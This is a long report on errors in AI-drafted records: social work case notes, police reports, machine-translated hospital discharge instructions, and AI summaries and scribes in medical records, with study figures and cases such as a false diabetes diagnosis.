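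Several social workers found the tone of the tools' writing too formal and academic. One said the way a tool referred to children was horrific, and spent a lot of time correcting it. Parker points out that a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries might be harder to spot than a false statement. A social worker can check a claim about suicide against her memory of the conversation, but she might notice a tendency to describe women's needs less urgently than men's, for example, only after comparing hundreds of records.

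Social workers are responsible for checking everything the tools write, but they differ widely in how they do it. Some go through the text line by line and end up saving no time. Others take about two minutes to look for glaring errors, then paste the text into the council's system. None of the interviewees thought that errors were getting into their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in the work of colleagues, many of whom were presumably just as confident.

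Some councils forbid AI transcription in statutory assessments and safeguarding, while others allow it if the person consents and the social worker reviews the output. Some police forces ban it from meetings they attend with social workers and children.

Most of the social workers were enthusiastic all the same. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, and some could work normal hours for the first time in years. They could pay attention to a family instead of a laptop. Some thought the tools recorded details that they themselves would have forgotten. One reported seeing four times as many people a month. Neurodivergent staff found the tools particularly helpful.

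Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, in Scotland, described similar benefits in the CELCIS webinar. Children's social workers there worked an average of nine unpaid hours a week and spent much of the week on administration. In a pilot with the adult protection team, a tool called Magic Notes saved staff up to nine hours a week. Morgan compares it to a dictaphone with a typist built in. Unlike a typist taking dictation, though, Magic Notes also lists the actions from a meeting, which requires deciding what was important.

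Morgan requires staff to edit every note, and wants managers to make sure that records are personal to the child and don't look as if AI wrote them. Personal records are better, but AI-sounding prose made the lawyer in Victoria suspicious. If staff remove that style but miss an error, later readers lose a useful warning. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends making AI-generated care records easy to identify.

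Public support for these tools seems to depend on whether social workers check the output. Jed Meers, a legal researcher at the University of York, described an experiment in which carers in England read one of three versions of a social care assessment. The social worker took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked its summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. Approval dropped on nearly every measure when no check was mentioned. With a check, the tool scored higher than hand-written notes for transparency but lower for privacy. The carers probably assumed the check would be more thorough than a two-minute skim.

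### The officer who became a frog

In the United States, the best-known AI tool for writing police reports is Draft One, made by Axon, which also sells body cameras. It drafts a report from the audio recorded by an officer's camera. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) found that a small but growing number of departments in the state use such tools. *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (McWhinney, 2026) reports that the department asked companies for information about their products in July 2026.

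In December 2025, news broke that AI software being tested by police in Heber City, Utah, had drafted a report in which an officer turned into a frog. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) explains that the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background, and the software treated its dialogue as part of the incident. The department corrected the report. "That's when we learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports," a sergeant told a local television station, as quoted in Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog*.

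Nobody would believe this report, so the error did little harm. But the software could make the same mistake with a more realistic film. If a character in a crime drama had shouted "I'll kill you," the software could have attributed the threat to the suspect, and the draft would have looked like a normal police report. Even if the officer didn't remember hearing a threat, he might assume that the microphone had picked up something he missed.

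*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) explains why officers may not catch such errors. The study reports that Hertfordshire Constabulary in England tried an AI tool that transcribed calls and drafted summaries and reports, and has since stopped using it. Officers are unlikely to fix mistakes in a transcript because they will not remember the whole conversation, and listening to the recording again takes a long time.

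Evidence from the United States supports this concern. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, report that studies have found errors in AI-assisted reports even after officers reviewed them, and that the same studies found no time savings. One of these, by Ian Adams and colleagues, is titled *Artificial Intelligence Does Not Improve Police Report Writing Speed* (listed in the references of *From Weapons to Events*, 2026). Axon claims that Draft One halves the time officers spend writing. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, decided not to keep it after a three-month trial (Techdirt, *Anchorage Police Department*, 2025).

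Prosecutors, who rely on these reports in court, are also wary. The prosecutor in Wayne County, which includes Detroit, has urged caution. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports that the prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, warned police agencies in November 2026 about disclosing AI use in narratives. If police disclose it, a defence lawyer at least knows to compare the report with the video.

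Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2026) warns in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a company selling both report-writing software and other police technology has an interest in how the reports portray its products. It could train the software to leave out unflattering details about them.

### How a draft becomes someone's observation

In both professions, a model drafts an account from notes or audio, and a social worker or police officer approves it. The account then enters the official record under that person's name, and a judge, a prosecutor or the next social worker on the case reads it as what that person saw and thought. Unless someone has marked the AI's contribution, these readers cannot tell which sentences the person wrote and which they only left in from the AI's draft. Medical AI scribes create records in much the same way.

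An AI-drafted case note is often the only record, and later assessments may build on it, whereas caseworkers using the asylum summaries in Britain also have the interview transcript. The Ada Lovelace Institute, quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, warns of "new mechanisms for people's experiences to be misrepresented". Police reports are somewhat easier to challenge because the body-camera video usually survives, but someone has to check the report against it.

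The author may not be a reliable check later either. An officer who testifies a year after an arrest will probably reread the report first, and may come to remember events as the draft described them. His testimony would then seem to confirm the report, even though both came from the same draft.

OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) treats personal information written by a generative AI tool as newly collected under Victorian privacy law, not just a rewording of what someone already knew. This fits the child protection case, which the guidance still cites. On OVIC's findings, no practitioner had judged the doll to be a sign of good parenting before ChatGPT wrote that it was.

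It is less clear who should answer for such statements. Social workers accept responsibility for the records they approve, and the Ada Lovelace Institute warns that they could face professional or legal consequences for the tools' errors. Bruff asked whether responsibility should extend to the companies that make the underlying models, and how much weight a court should give an AI-generated record compared with one a person wrote.

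### Reports written without AI also contain errors

A tired social worker who writes up five visits from memory will leave out some details and get others wrong. Parker accepts that AI tools, used responsibly, may produce records as good as or better than an overstretched social worker's own notes. The review in Victoria gives this argument some support, because it found shallow risk assessments that nobody could confidently attribute to ChatGPT.

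Paperwork can also harm children by taking time away from visits. British social workers spend only about 20% of their working week face to face with the people they support, according to Parker. If a tool frees enough time for another visit, the social worker may notice a danger that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. A ban on AI drafting could therefore leave some children worse off, even if it prevented every error like the one about the doll.

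It is still unclear whether AI-drafted records contain more serious errors than ordinary ones, because councils have mostly measured how much time the tools save. In a fair test, researchers would record visits with the families' consent. Some social workers would write their own notes, and others would review AI drafts under their normal workload. Assessors who did not know which notes were AI-drafted would then compare all the notes with the recordings and count omissions as well as false statements.

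The argument that AI saves time is weaker for the police, since studies have found no saving. It is stronger for social workers, but the figures are mostly their own estimates and range from an occasional two or three minutes to half the time they spend on documents. Once staff have used Magic Notes for a year, Dumfries and Galloway plans to repeat its study of how they spend their working week. The results will be more useful if they include the time spent checking the notes.

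## Machine-translated hospital instructions

A patient leaving hospital takes home written instructions about her medicines, her next appointment and the symptoms that mean she should return. If she doesn't read English, a doctor or nurse may run the instructions through a translation tool. Neither the clinician nor the patient can read both versions, so neither can check the translation against the original.

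Many hospitals have ready-made leaflets in several languages for common conditions, but text that a clinician writes for one patient, such as instructions for a changed dose, has to be translated separately. Professional translators commonly need several days for this, according to *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025), and by then the patient is at home. Machine translation takes seconds. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 57% of US physicians were using AI translation or planned to start within a year.

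### Google Translate in 2019 and 2021

*Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) was the first widely cited test of the modern Google Translate. It used 100 sets of free-text instructions from an emergency department, with extra weight on changes of medicine. Google translated the 647 sentences into Spanish and Chinese, bilingual translators put them back into English, and clinicians compared the results with the originals. The Spanish was accurate for 92% of sentences and the Chinese for 81%. Clinicians thought that 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could cause significant harm.

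The risk per patient was higher than the risk per sentence, because each patient gets several sentences. There were 15 potentially harmful sentences in Spanish and 50 in Chinese. If each was in a different set of instructions, 15% of the Spanish sets and 50% of the Chinese sets contained one. Sentences about medicines were potentially harmful more often than average, at 6% in Spanish and 16% in Chinese.

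Many of the errors began with careless English. One clinician typed "low back stain" instead of "strain", and the software translated it as a spot on the patient's back. "ED", for emergency department, became "education department" in Chinese. In Spanish, a warning to come back "if you pass out" became "if it happens outside". An English reader would have understood all three original phrases from context.

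Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) tested more languages in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*. They translated 20 common instructions into seven languages and asked 20 bilingual volunteers, none of them health workers or linguists, to explain what each one meant. The meaning survived in 94% of judgements for Spanish, 90% for Tagalog, 82.5% for Korean, 82% for Chinese, 77.5% for Vietnamese, 67.5% for Farsi and 55% for Armenian. Only two people judged the Armenian, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 71%. The volunteers' results for Spanish and Chinese were close to those of Khoong's clinicians, which makes both studies more credible.

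In the Armenian version, ibuprofen for pain became an "anti-tank missile", which most people would recognise as a mistake. A more believable error appeared in the Chinese version of instructions for a patient to stop taking Coumadin, a blood thinner, because her level was too high. "Coumadin" was translated as "soybean", so she might think the advice was about her diet and keep taking the drug.

### How "hold" became "keep taking"

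The most instructive error in Khoong's study concerns an instruction about a kidney medicine. Clinicians rated both translations life-threatening.

| English original | Spanish, translated back | Chinese, translated back |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Keep | Keep taking |
| the kidney medicine | the medication for the kidney | kidney medicine |
| until you have a chance to speak with | until you have the chance to talk with | until you talk to |
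| your kidney doctor | your kidney doctor | your kidney doctor |

In a hospital, to "hold" a medicine means to stop giving or taking it for now, but in ordinary English, to hold something is to keep it. Google Translate used the ordinary sense and left the rest of the sentence almost unchanged. As a result, "until" marks the end of a period of taking the drug in the Chinese, rather than the end of a pause as in the English. A patient who follows the translation therefore takes the drug on exactly the days when the doctor wanted her to stop.

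The Spanish translation is vaguer. A patient told to "keep" the medicine might harmlessly leave the bottle in a cupboard, or she might carry on taking it. Back-translation would have exposed the Chinese error immediately, but it might not have exposed the Spanish one, because a busy nurse who already knew what she meant could read "keep the medication" as close enough to "hold". Typing "do not take" instead would have prevented the ambiguity, and Khoong and colleagues advise clinicians to avoid jargon for this reason.

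Both translations read well, but Briva-Iglesias (2026) warns in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* that fluent output is not necessarily clinically safe.

A translation can also leave out an instruction entirely. Martos and colleagues describe a plan, apparently for asthma, that tells a patient who feels unwell to take her rescue medication and her usual controller medicines. The translation kept "I do not feel good" but left out what to do about it. The omission received the worst score on their scale, "harms patient". It is unclear from the example whether the software or a human translator dropped the line.

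### What newer systems get right, and in which languages

Language models now translate patient instructions into Spanish about as well as professional translators. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model in Translating Patient Instructions to Spanish*, Ray, Kats and colleagues (2025) had three professional medical translators score translations of 20 real sets of paediatric patient instructions from 0 to 100. The average scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o and for human translators differed by 1.6 points, and the reviewers preferred GPT-4o's version about half the time.

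Carreras Tartak (2026) reports even better results in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two medical interpreters reviewed 100 real sets of emergency instructions translated by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One reviewer gave one translation a low score because of its word for "concussion", but the word was judged acceptable on a second look. The researchers had refined their prompt on the hospital's own instructions, so a clinician who pastes text into a chatbot may not do as well.

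The best evidence of progress in Chinese comes from a follow-up study by Khoong's team. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency instructions. Both tools translated at least 90% of sentences correctly into Spanish and Chinese, compared with 81% for Chinese in 2019. A later review, *Beyond translation*, gives the Russian figures as about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and about 80% for Google Translate, and reports that up to 6% of instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error. The samples differ, so the size of the improvement is approximate, but 6% of whole sets is far better than the 2019 result for Chinese, when 8% of single sentences were potentially harmful.

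Progress in other languages is uneven. Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation*, tested GPT-4o on 20 real texts in six languages. Linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the translations without knowing who or what had produced them. GPT-4o matched professional translators in Spanish and Bengali, did somewhat worse in Chinese and Arabic, and was worst in Armenian and Somali. Its Armenian translations scored 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, against 3.6 for the professional ones. The Bengali result was surprising because researchers usually count Bengali as a low-resource language. A hospital can't safely guess how a tool will perform in one language from its results in another.

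Martos and colleagues found the largest gaps. They split 34 real instruction sheets from Seattle Children's Hospital into 148 sections, and professional translators scored machine and human versions without being told which was which. An error counted as clinically impactful if it could harm the patient or impair or delay their care.

| Language | Sections with an impactful error: AI | Sections: professional | Whole sheets with at least one: AI | Whole sheets: professional |
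|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The translations came from Microsoft's Azure translator, an older type of system built only for translation. The hospital had also considered a language model, but its language staff preferred the older type's output in a trial of two sheets per language, and its technical leaders feared that a language model would make things up. The results are therefore weak evidence about the best models, but they show the kind of translation a careful children's hospital might have given its patients.

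The most encouraging results for low-resource languages come from Anyaegbuna and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 on 22 patient leaflets in eight languages. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, Tagalog and Haitian Creole scored about 0.95, the same as Spanish. Two years earlier, *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation* (Brewster, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) had found potentially significant errors in 33% of ChatGPT-4's Haitian Creole translations.

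The two figures measure different things, though. In 2024 people rated the translations, whereas in 2026 software translated each leaflet back into English and compared the result with the original. The leaflets were also polished public documents, not notes typed at the end of a shift, and the models may have seen them in training. Translation into Haitian Creole has probably improved a great deal, but these scores don't show how many dangerous errors remain.

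### How often people make the same mistakes

Defenders of machine translation object that critics compare it with perfection, and the Seattle results partly support them. Professional translators made at least one clinically impactful error in 59% of the Chinese sheets and 32% of the Somali ones, though some of these errors were minor, since the threshold included anything that might delay care. In the 2024 study of Haitian Creole, professionals made potentially significant errors in 8.3% of translations.

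The evidence on spoken interpreting is older. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* summarises a 2012 study of 57 recorded visits by Spanish speakers to children's emergency departments. About 12% of professional interpreters' errors were clinically significant, compared with 22% for untrained helpers and 20% when there was no interpreter. Among the professionals, the share was 2% for those with more than 100 hours of training and 12% for those with less. These are percentages of errors, not of sentences, so they can't be compared with the figures for written translation.

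Human interpreters have made mistakes that look similar. A systematic review, *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients*, lists errors from an earlier study of 13 recorded visits. Interpreters left out questions about drug allergies and instructions on the dose of antibiotics. One told a mother to put amoxicillin, an antibiotic that children swallow, into her child's ears.

In a more recent test, trained interpreters did much better than an app. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) compared their translations of 14 passages of real physicians' speech, with the "ums" left in, into six languages. A clinician found significant errors in 33% of the app's versions and 5% of the interpreters'. The app's rate was 14% for Spanish and Vietnamese together, and 43% for Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili together. The interpreters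 worked from recordings, which may have been easier than interpreting a live consultation. Still, the test used the version of Google Translate available in early 2026, so the app's errors can't be blamed on old technology.

### What patients get without machine translation

Without machine translation, many patients would still not get a trained interpreter. *Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments* (Li, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 28 studies and found that staff used professional interpreters in only 29% of the visits that needed one, and in 16% of such visits by adults. The rate varied greatly between hospitals but did not clearly improve over the years.

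Written instructions may be even harder to get. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received instructions in it. *Understanding Language Barriers within Patient Portals*, from the Lucile Packard Foundation for Children's Health, reports that Spanish-speaking caregivers who get medical information in English often put it through a translation tool themselves or ask a child or another relative to translate. If a hospital refuses to use machine translation, patients may therefore still use it on their own phones without a clinician knowing.

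Khoong defended Google Translate to Kurtzman, who reported the 2019 study for the University of California, as "definitely more useful than not providing anything at all". This is convincing for a whole instruction sheet but less so for a single dangerous line. A patient who can't read the English sheet may ask a pharmacist about it, but she has no reason to ask if a fluent translation wrongly tells her to keep taking the kidney medicine.

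Hospitals can avoid some of the risk of mistranslation by giving the patient the English text along with the translation. Khoong and colleagues recommend doing this, adding a warning that a machine produced the translation, and having the patient read it while someone explains the instructions aloud. Taira and colleagues recommend using an interpreter instead of machine translation. The patient gets the English sheet, the interpreter goes through it with her by phone, and she repeats the instructions in her own words. This is safer, but most emergency patients who need an interpreter don't get one.

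### Ratings of harm are not injuries

"Potential harm" in these studies is a reader's prediction of what could happen if a patient followed a faulty sentence. The researchers made the translations for their experiments and did not track what happened to patients, so the 2% and 8% figures from 2019 are not injury rates.

There could be far fewer injuries than dangerous sentences, because a patient may already have been told at her bedside to stop a drug, or a relative may read the English version. There could also be more injuries than a clinician would predict, if a confusing sheet makes her give up on the whole treatment.

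Language errors in hospitals injure people. Anyaegbuna and colleagues cite evidence that medical errors are more likely to cause physical harm when the patient has limited English. *Language Interpretation and Translation*, published by the US National Academy of Medicine, describes a catastrophic failure of interpretation involving an 18-year-old Spanish speaker, though that case did not involve machine translation.

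An injury caused by a machine translation would be hard to recognise. Suppose the kidney patient comes back a week later, seriously ill. Her hospital record contains the correct English instruction to hold the medicine, and the mistranslation may exist only on a sheet of paper at her home. Her doctors would probably conclude that she had ignored their advice, unless someone who could read both languages asked to see the sheet.

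### Whether better models will solve the problem

Better models have already solved much of the problem of common errors in widely used languages. For Spanish, the recent studies give little reason to think that a professional translator working alone is safer than a good language model. The newest models in these studies date from late 2025, and current ones are probably better. A model that handles context well should also translate a doctor's "hold" to mean "stop".

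Average scores are a much weaker guide to rare, serious errors. Claude's Spanish translations scored a mean of 5.0 out of 5 for avoiding clinical harm. If every reviewer had given one of the 100 sheets the worst possible score and the rest full marks, the mean would have been 4.96, which still rounds to 5.0. Carreras Tartak also counted individual low scores, which would have revealed such a sheet even though the average would not.

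Even a perfect count leaves room for doubt. If a tool gets a proportion *p* of sheets seriously wrong, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* sheets is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains plausible after a clean result, by the usual 5% standard, is given by

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If reviewers find no dangerous errors in 100 translated instruction sheets, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a hospital that sends home 10,000 Spanish-speaking patients a year would give 300 of them a dangerous sheet. Wu and colleagues found no potentially harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's translations into Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese, and five in those by Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. But they tested only four sets of instructions, or 12 translations per tool, so ChatGPT-4's true rate could have been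 above 20%. To show that serious errors affect fewer than one sheet in 1,000, reviewers would need to find none in about 3,000 sheets, and repeat this for each language.

Few hospitals could pay for that, and automatic scores are a poor substitute. *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Lammert, 2026) describes a University of Colorado study that compared such scores with clinicians' reviews of Spanish translations by language models. The scores often failed to detect wrong medicine instructions, lost negations and missing warnings about when to return. One of the researchers, Yanjun Gao, explained that "take with food" and "do not take with food" share most of their words and so can score as similar. The overlap is even greater in a whole sheet. Dropping one "not" from the median Seattle sheet, which had 243 words, would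 leave more than 99% of the words unchanged.

Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may miss invented doses and reversed instructions. They conclude that their results cannot justify relaxing the human review that US rules generally require for critical documents.

Patients also don't always get the best model. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) compared a leading commercial model with five smaller ones that a clinic could run on its own computers. The models answered medical questions in English and in Hausa, a West African language. Reviewers judged 5% of the smaller models' English answers and 38% of their Hausa answers harmful, but none of the leading model's answers in either language. The study tested medical advice rather than translation, but hospitals face similar choices when they buy translation software. The Boston hospital in Carreras Tartak's study picked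 Claude 3.5 Sonnet partly for its cost and speed, and because it was available on a system approved for patient data.

Better models could increase the total number of serious errors while making each sheet safer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital translates 1,000 sheets a year with a tool that gets 5% seriously wrong, and that a linguist who checks each one against the English catches four-fifths of the errors. Ten bad sheets reach patients. If a new tool gets only 0.5% wrong, the hospital might translate 20,000 sheets and stop checking them, and then 100 bad ones would reach patients. A tenfold fall in the tool's error rate would therefore not mean that patients were safe. The second arrangement could still be better, because 19,000 more people would get instructions in their own language, nearly all of them correct.

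Hospitals that can't wait days for a human translation can have a professional linguist edit a machine translation rather than use it unchecked. In the 2025 study by Brewster and colleagues, professional linguists also edited GPT-4o's drafts. The edited versions scored about as well as ordinary professional translations overall, and better in Armenian, Bengali and Spanish. They took an average of 7 minutes each, compared with 17 for ordinary professional translations. The University of Colorado researchers suggest concentrating human checks on high-risk content, which would include instructions about medicines and warnings about when to return to hospital.

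Editing works only if the linguist does enough of it. The Armenian and Somali machine drafts were both poor. Editors spent 11 minutes on each Armenian draft, almost as long as a fresh translation took, but only about 4 minutes on each Somali draft, compared with 21 for a fresh translation. Raters found only the edited Somali versions less complete and less fluent than the professionals' own translations, perhaps because the editors trusted the drafts too much.

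## False entries in medical records from AI summaries

A false entry in a medical record is harder to correct than a discharge sheet mistranslated by a machine. The hospital usually still has the correct English version of the sheet, whereas the record is itself what doctors consult to check the facts. The patient could tell them the entry is wrong, but she may never see it.

AI now writes parts of these records in two ways. Some tools summarise the letters that hospitals send to a patient's general practitioner (GP), and AI scribes draft the doctor's note of a consultation. Scribes have spread quickly. More than 40% of Australian doctors use them, according to Cullen (2026), in *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?*

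### The man who did not have diabetes

In 2025 a healthy London man in his mid-twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening, an annual check for people with diabetes. He had never had diabetes and assumed the letter was a clerical error. At a routine blood test the next day, the nurse asked about his diabetes. They looked through his notes and found summaries written by AI. Nolan (2025) reports the case in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, an article for Fortune magazine, which also reviewed the man's records.

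The false diagnosis came from an entry labelled "generated by Annie AI". Annie, a tool from Anima Health, summarises documents that arrive at a GP practice and suggests codes (standard labels for diagnoses and treatments) for them. The entry dated from around the time the man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it didn't mention tonsillitis. It described chest pain and shortness of breath, and gave the cause as "likely angina due to coronary artery disease". It also recorded type 2 diabetes and a list of medicines with their doses.

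The entry also gave a false address for the hospital, placing "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road in "Health City", with an invented postcode. These look like the placeholder names in a sample document. Annie may have failed to read the real letter and generated a typical one instead, or a test document may have ended up in the man's file. Both explanations are guesses, because Anima Health did not respond to Fortune's questions.

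| Step | What went wrong | What might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Annie described a different illness and an invented hospital | Software that compares the names and diagnoses in a summary with the letter |
| Human check | A member of staff noticed the mistakes but saved the uncorrected version | Software that keeps only the corrected version |
| Medical record | A false diagnosis of diabetes went onto the man's record | A second check on any new long-term diagnosis |
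| Screening invitation | The screening service apparently relied on the record | A search for a blood test confirming diabetes |
| Patient | He took the letter for a clerical error | The nurse's question, at an appointment booked for another reason |

Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, called this a "one-off case of human error". He said the practice's medical summariser, a staff member who processes incoming documents, had spotted the mistakes and was correcting them, but got distracted and saved the original version by accident. Noble added that AI never processes documents at the practice, because Anima only suggests codes and a summary to a human reviewer.

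Human review had therefore partly worked, because the summariser recognised that the summary was wrong and would have needed the hospital's letter to correct it. But the false version was then saved to the record by mistake. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" if an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Noble blamed the person who saved the text, although the AI system had written it.

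It is also hard to know whether this was the only case. The practice would have to compare its other AI summaries with the original letters, and Noble did not mention any such check. The man found this error because he knew he was not diabetic and happened to see a nurse the next day. He then learned where the entry had come from by its label. An older patient who already took several medicines might have gone to the screening without asking why.

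Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* quotes one other patient who complained about the company's software. The patient had used Anima to describe their symptoms before seeing a GP, and said that several times the GP had clearly not seen what they had entered and "things" were missed as a result. Anima was collecting symptoms here, not summarising letters, and the patient could not know exactly where the information had been lost.

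Annie is registered in Britain as a Class I medical device, the low-risk category that also includes bandages.

### How a false entry spreads

A GP practice may hold hundreds of pages of letters about one patient. It keeps a summary and a list of diagnoses so that nobody has to reread them all. People who use the record later rarely have a reason to look up the letter behind an entry, and those outside the practice may not have access to it.

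The false address in the London case would have alerted almost anyone who read it. But a screening service needs only the diabetes diagnosis, so the address would not be passed on with it. The false record of angina could have done more harm. If the man had later gone to an emergency department with chest pain, a doctor might have treated him as a heart patient and been slower to look for another cause.

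Life insurers may also rely on the record, because GPs normally use the patient's file to prepare the medical reports that insurers request. A false history of diabetes and heart disease could therefore raise the price of cover or lead an insurer to refuse it. None of the cases described here involves an insurer.

Correcting the original entry doesn't correct the copies. A referral letter written the week before would still list diabetes, and the hospital that received it might copy the diagnosis into its own notes. Someone who later compared the letter with the hospital's notes would find they agreed.

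*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes an experiment in which two AI scribes wrote notes of simulated consultations where an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe repeated 11 of the mistakes and the other repeated 12. Mistakes in interpreting patients were much more likely to reach the notes. The first scribe repeated 8 of these 10 mistakes, but only 3 of the 10 made in interpreting clinicians. The second repeated all 10 and only 2. This is probably because the clinicians spoke English, so the scribes had their original words as well as the translation. A scribe that could also process the patient's language might catch some of the interpreter's mistakes.

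An AI scribe can also record a patient's true account as the doctor's advice. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a draft note that contained the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a cardiology patient had talked about cancer treatment under other doctors. If the cardiologist had signed the draft, the next reader would have thought the cardiologist had considered and approved the chemotherapy.

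### Healthwatch England's warnings

At the end of August 2026, The Guardian reported that Healthwatch England, the official watchdog for patients, had warned about AI scribes. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* summarises the report. One patient was told they had demyelination, the nerve damage behind conditions such as multiple sclerosis. The test result was "null demyelination", meaning there was none, but the scribe left out "null".

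Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one with a similar name. A third left out a consultant's instruction that the patient ask for a repeat prescription of migraine medicine. In a fourth case, the scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to keep taking Prozac, an antidepressant the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. The Next Web concludes that no invented fact misled anyone in these cases, and that the scribes only got real sentences slightly wrong. That fits the demyelination case but not the Prozac one, where the scribe recorded advice the doctor never gave.

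Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) quotes a patient who said an AI summary gave them a wrong diagnosis, which they noticed because they worked in healthcare. The service eventually corrected it but called it a typo. The patient described the experience as "very traumatising". Another patient, who has a communication disability, found that AI-generated notes on the NHS app didn't match what they had meant to say.

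These stories come from a survey that 44 people chose to answer, so they cannot show how common the errors are. Healthwatch England acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether AI scribes produce more errors than clinicians' own notes. One patient found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones.

Its poll of 4,039 adults is more representative. Of the 2,795 who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used, though many of those appointments probably didn't involve one. But patients who don't know that software wrote their notes have less reason to check them, and in Healthwatch England's stories, patients found the mistakes. More than two-thirds of adults said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the clinician clearly committed to checking the text.

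### Notes that fill gaps with invented facts

Healthwatch England also repeats a case that the British Institute of Radiology described to the Health Service Journal. The recording of a consultation stopped halfway through, and the software "simply made up the second half".

Older transcription software had a smaller version of this problem. In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues reported that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of the recordings they tested, more often when the speaker paused for a long time. Newer systems have replaced the version they tested, but current AI scribes still invent details when the audio is unclear.

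For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and collected 565 notes, most of them in August 2026. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a doctor who believed the note might withhold it. In another consultation, the patient's name was inaudible, and the scribe called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

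Two of the scribes also invented physical examinations. A clinician on a telephone call said they would normally examine the patient but could not. The note still included an examination section describing the patient's rash. The patient had probably described it over the phone, but a later doctor would assume that a colleague had seen the rash.

Some of the errors could prevent patients from getting care they need. In one consultation, the patient still had to arrange an electrocardiogram, a test of the heart's rhythm, with reception, but the note recorded that the clinic had done it that day. Anyone relying on the note would have no reason to book the test and might wrongly assume the result had been normal.

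Developers can reduce this kind of invention by telling the model to record when information is missing. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tried different instructions for writing notes of mock GP consultations. One version told the model to enter "unknown" if the transcript did not give the status of a medical problem. Together with other changes to the wording and layout, this cut major additions from four to one across 25 notes, and major omissions from 24 to ten. They counted an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

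### How often AI notes contain errors

In one of the largest human checks of AI-written notes, Asgari and colleagues had fifty doctors compare 450 notes with their transcripts, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The transcripts did not support 1.47% of the sentences in the notes, and the notes wrongly left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Of the unsupported sentences, 44% were major errors, compared with 17% of the omissions. Nearly a third of the unsupported sentences involved a negation, as in the demyelination case.

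A rate of 1.47% sounds small, but the average note had 29 sentences. If the errors were independent of each other, the share of notes with at least one unsupported sentence would be

$$1-(1-0.0147)^{29} \approx 0.35$$

or about one note in three. For major errors alone, the same calculation gives about one in six. Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would make the true shares lower. Omissions were more common. The notes contained an average of 3.8 each, and there were about two major omissions for every three notes.

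These averages cover 18 experiments with different instructions, some of which worked badly. In one experiment, the model had to break the transcript into short facts and then write the note from them. This produced 25 major additions in 25 notes, while the best instructions produced one. A hospital buying a scribe usually can't see the instructions given to the model, so it can't assume that a well-known model will give good results.

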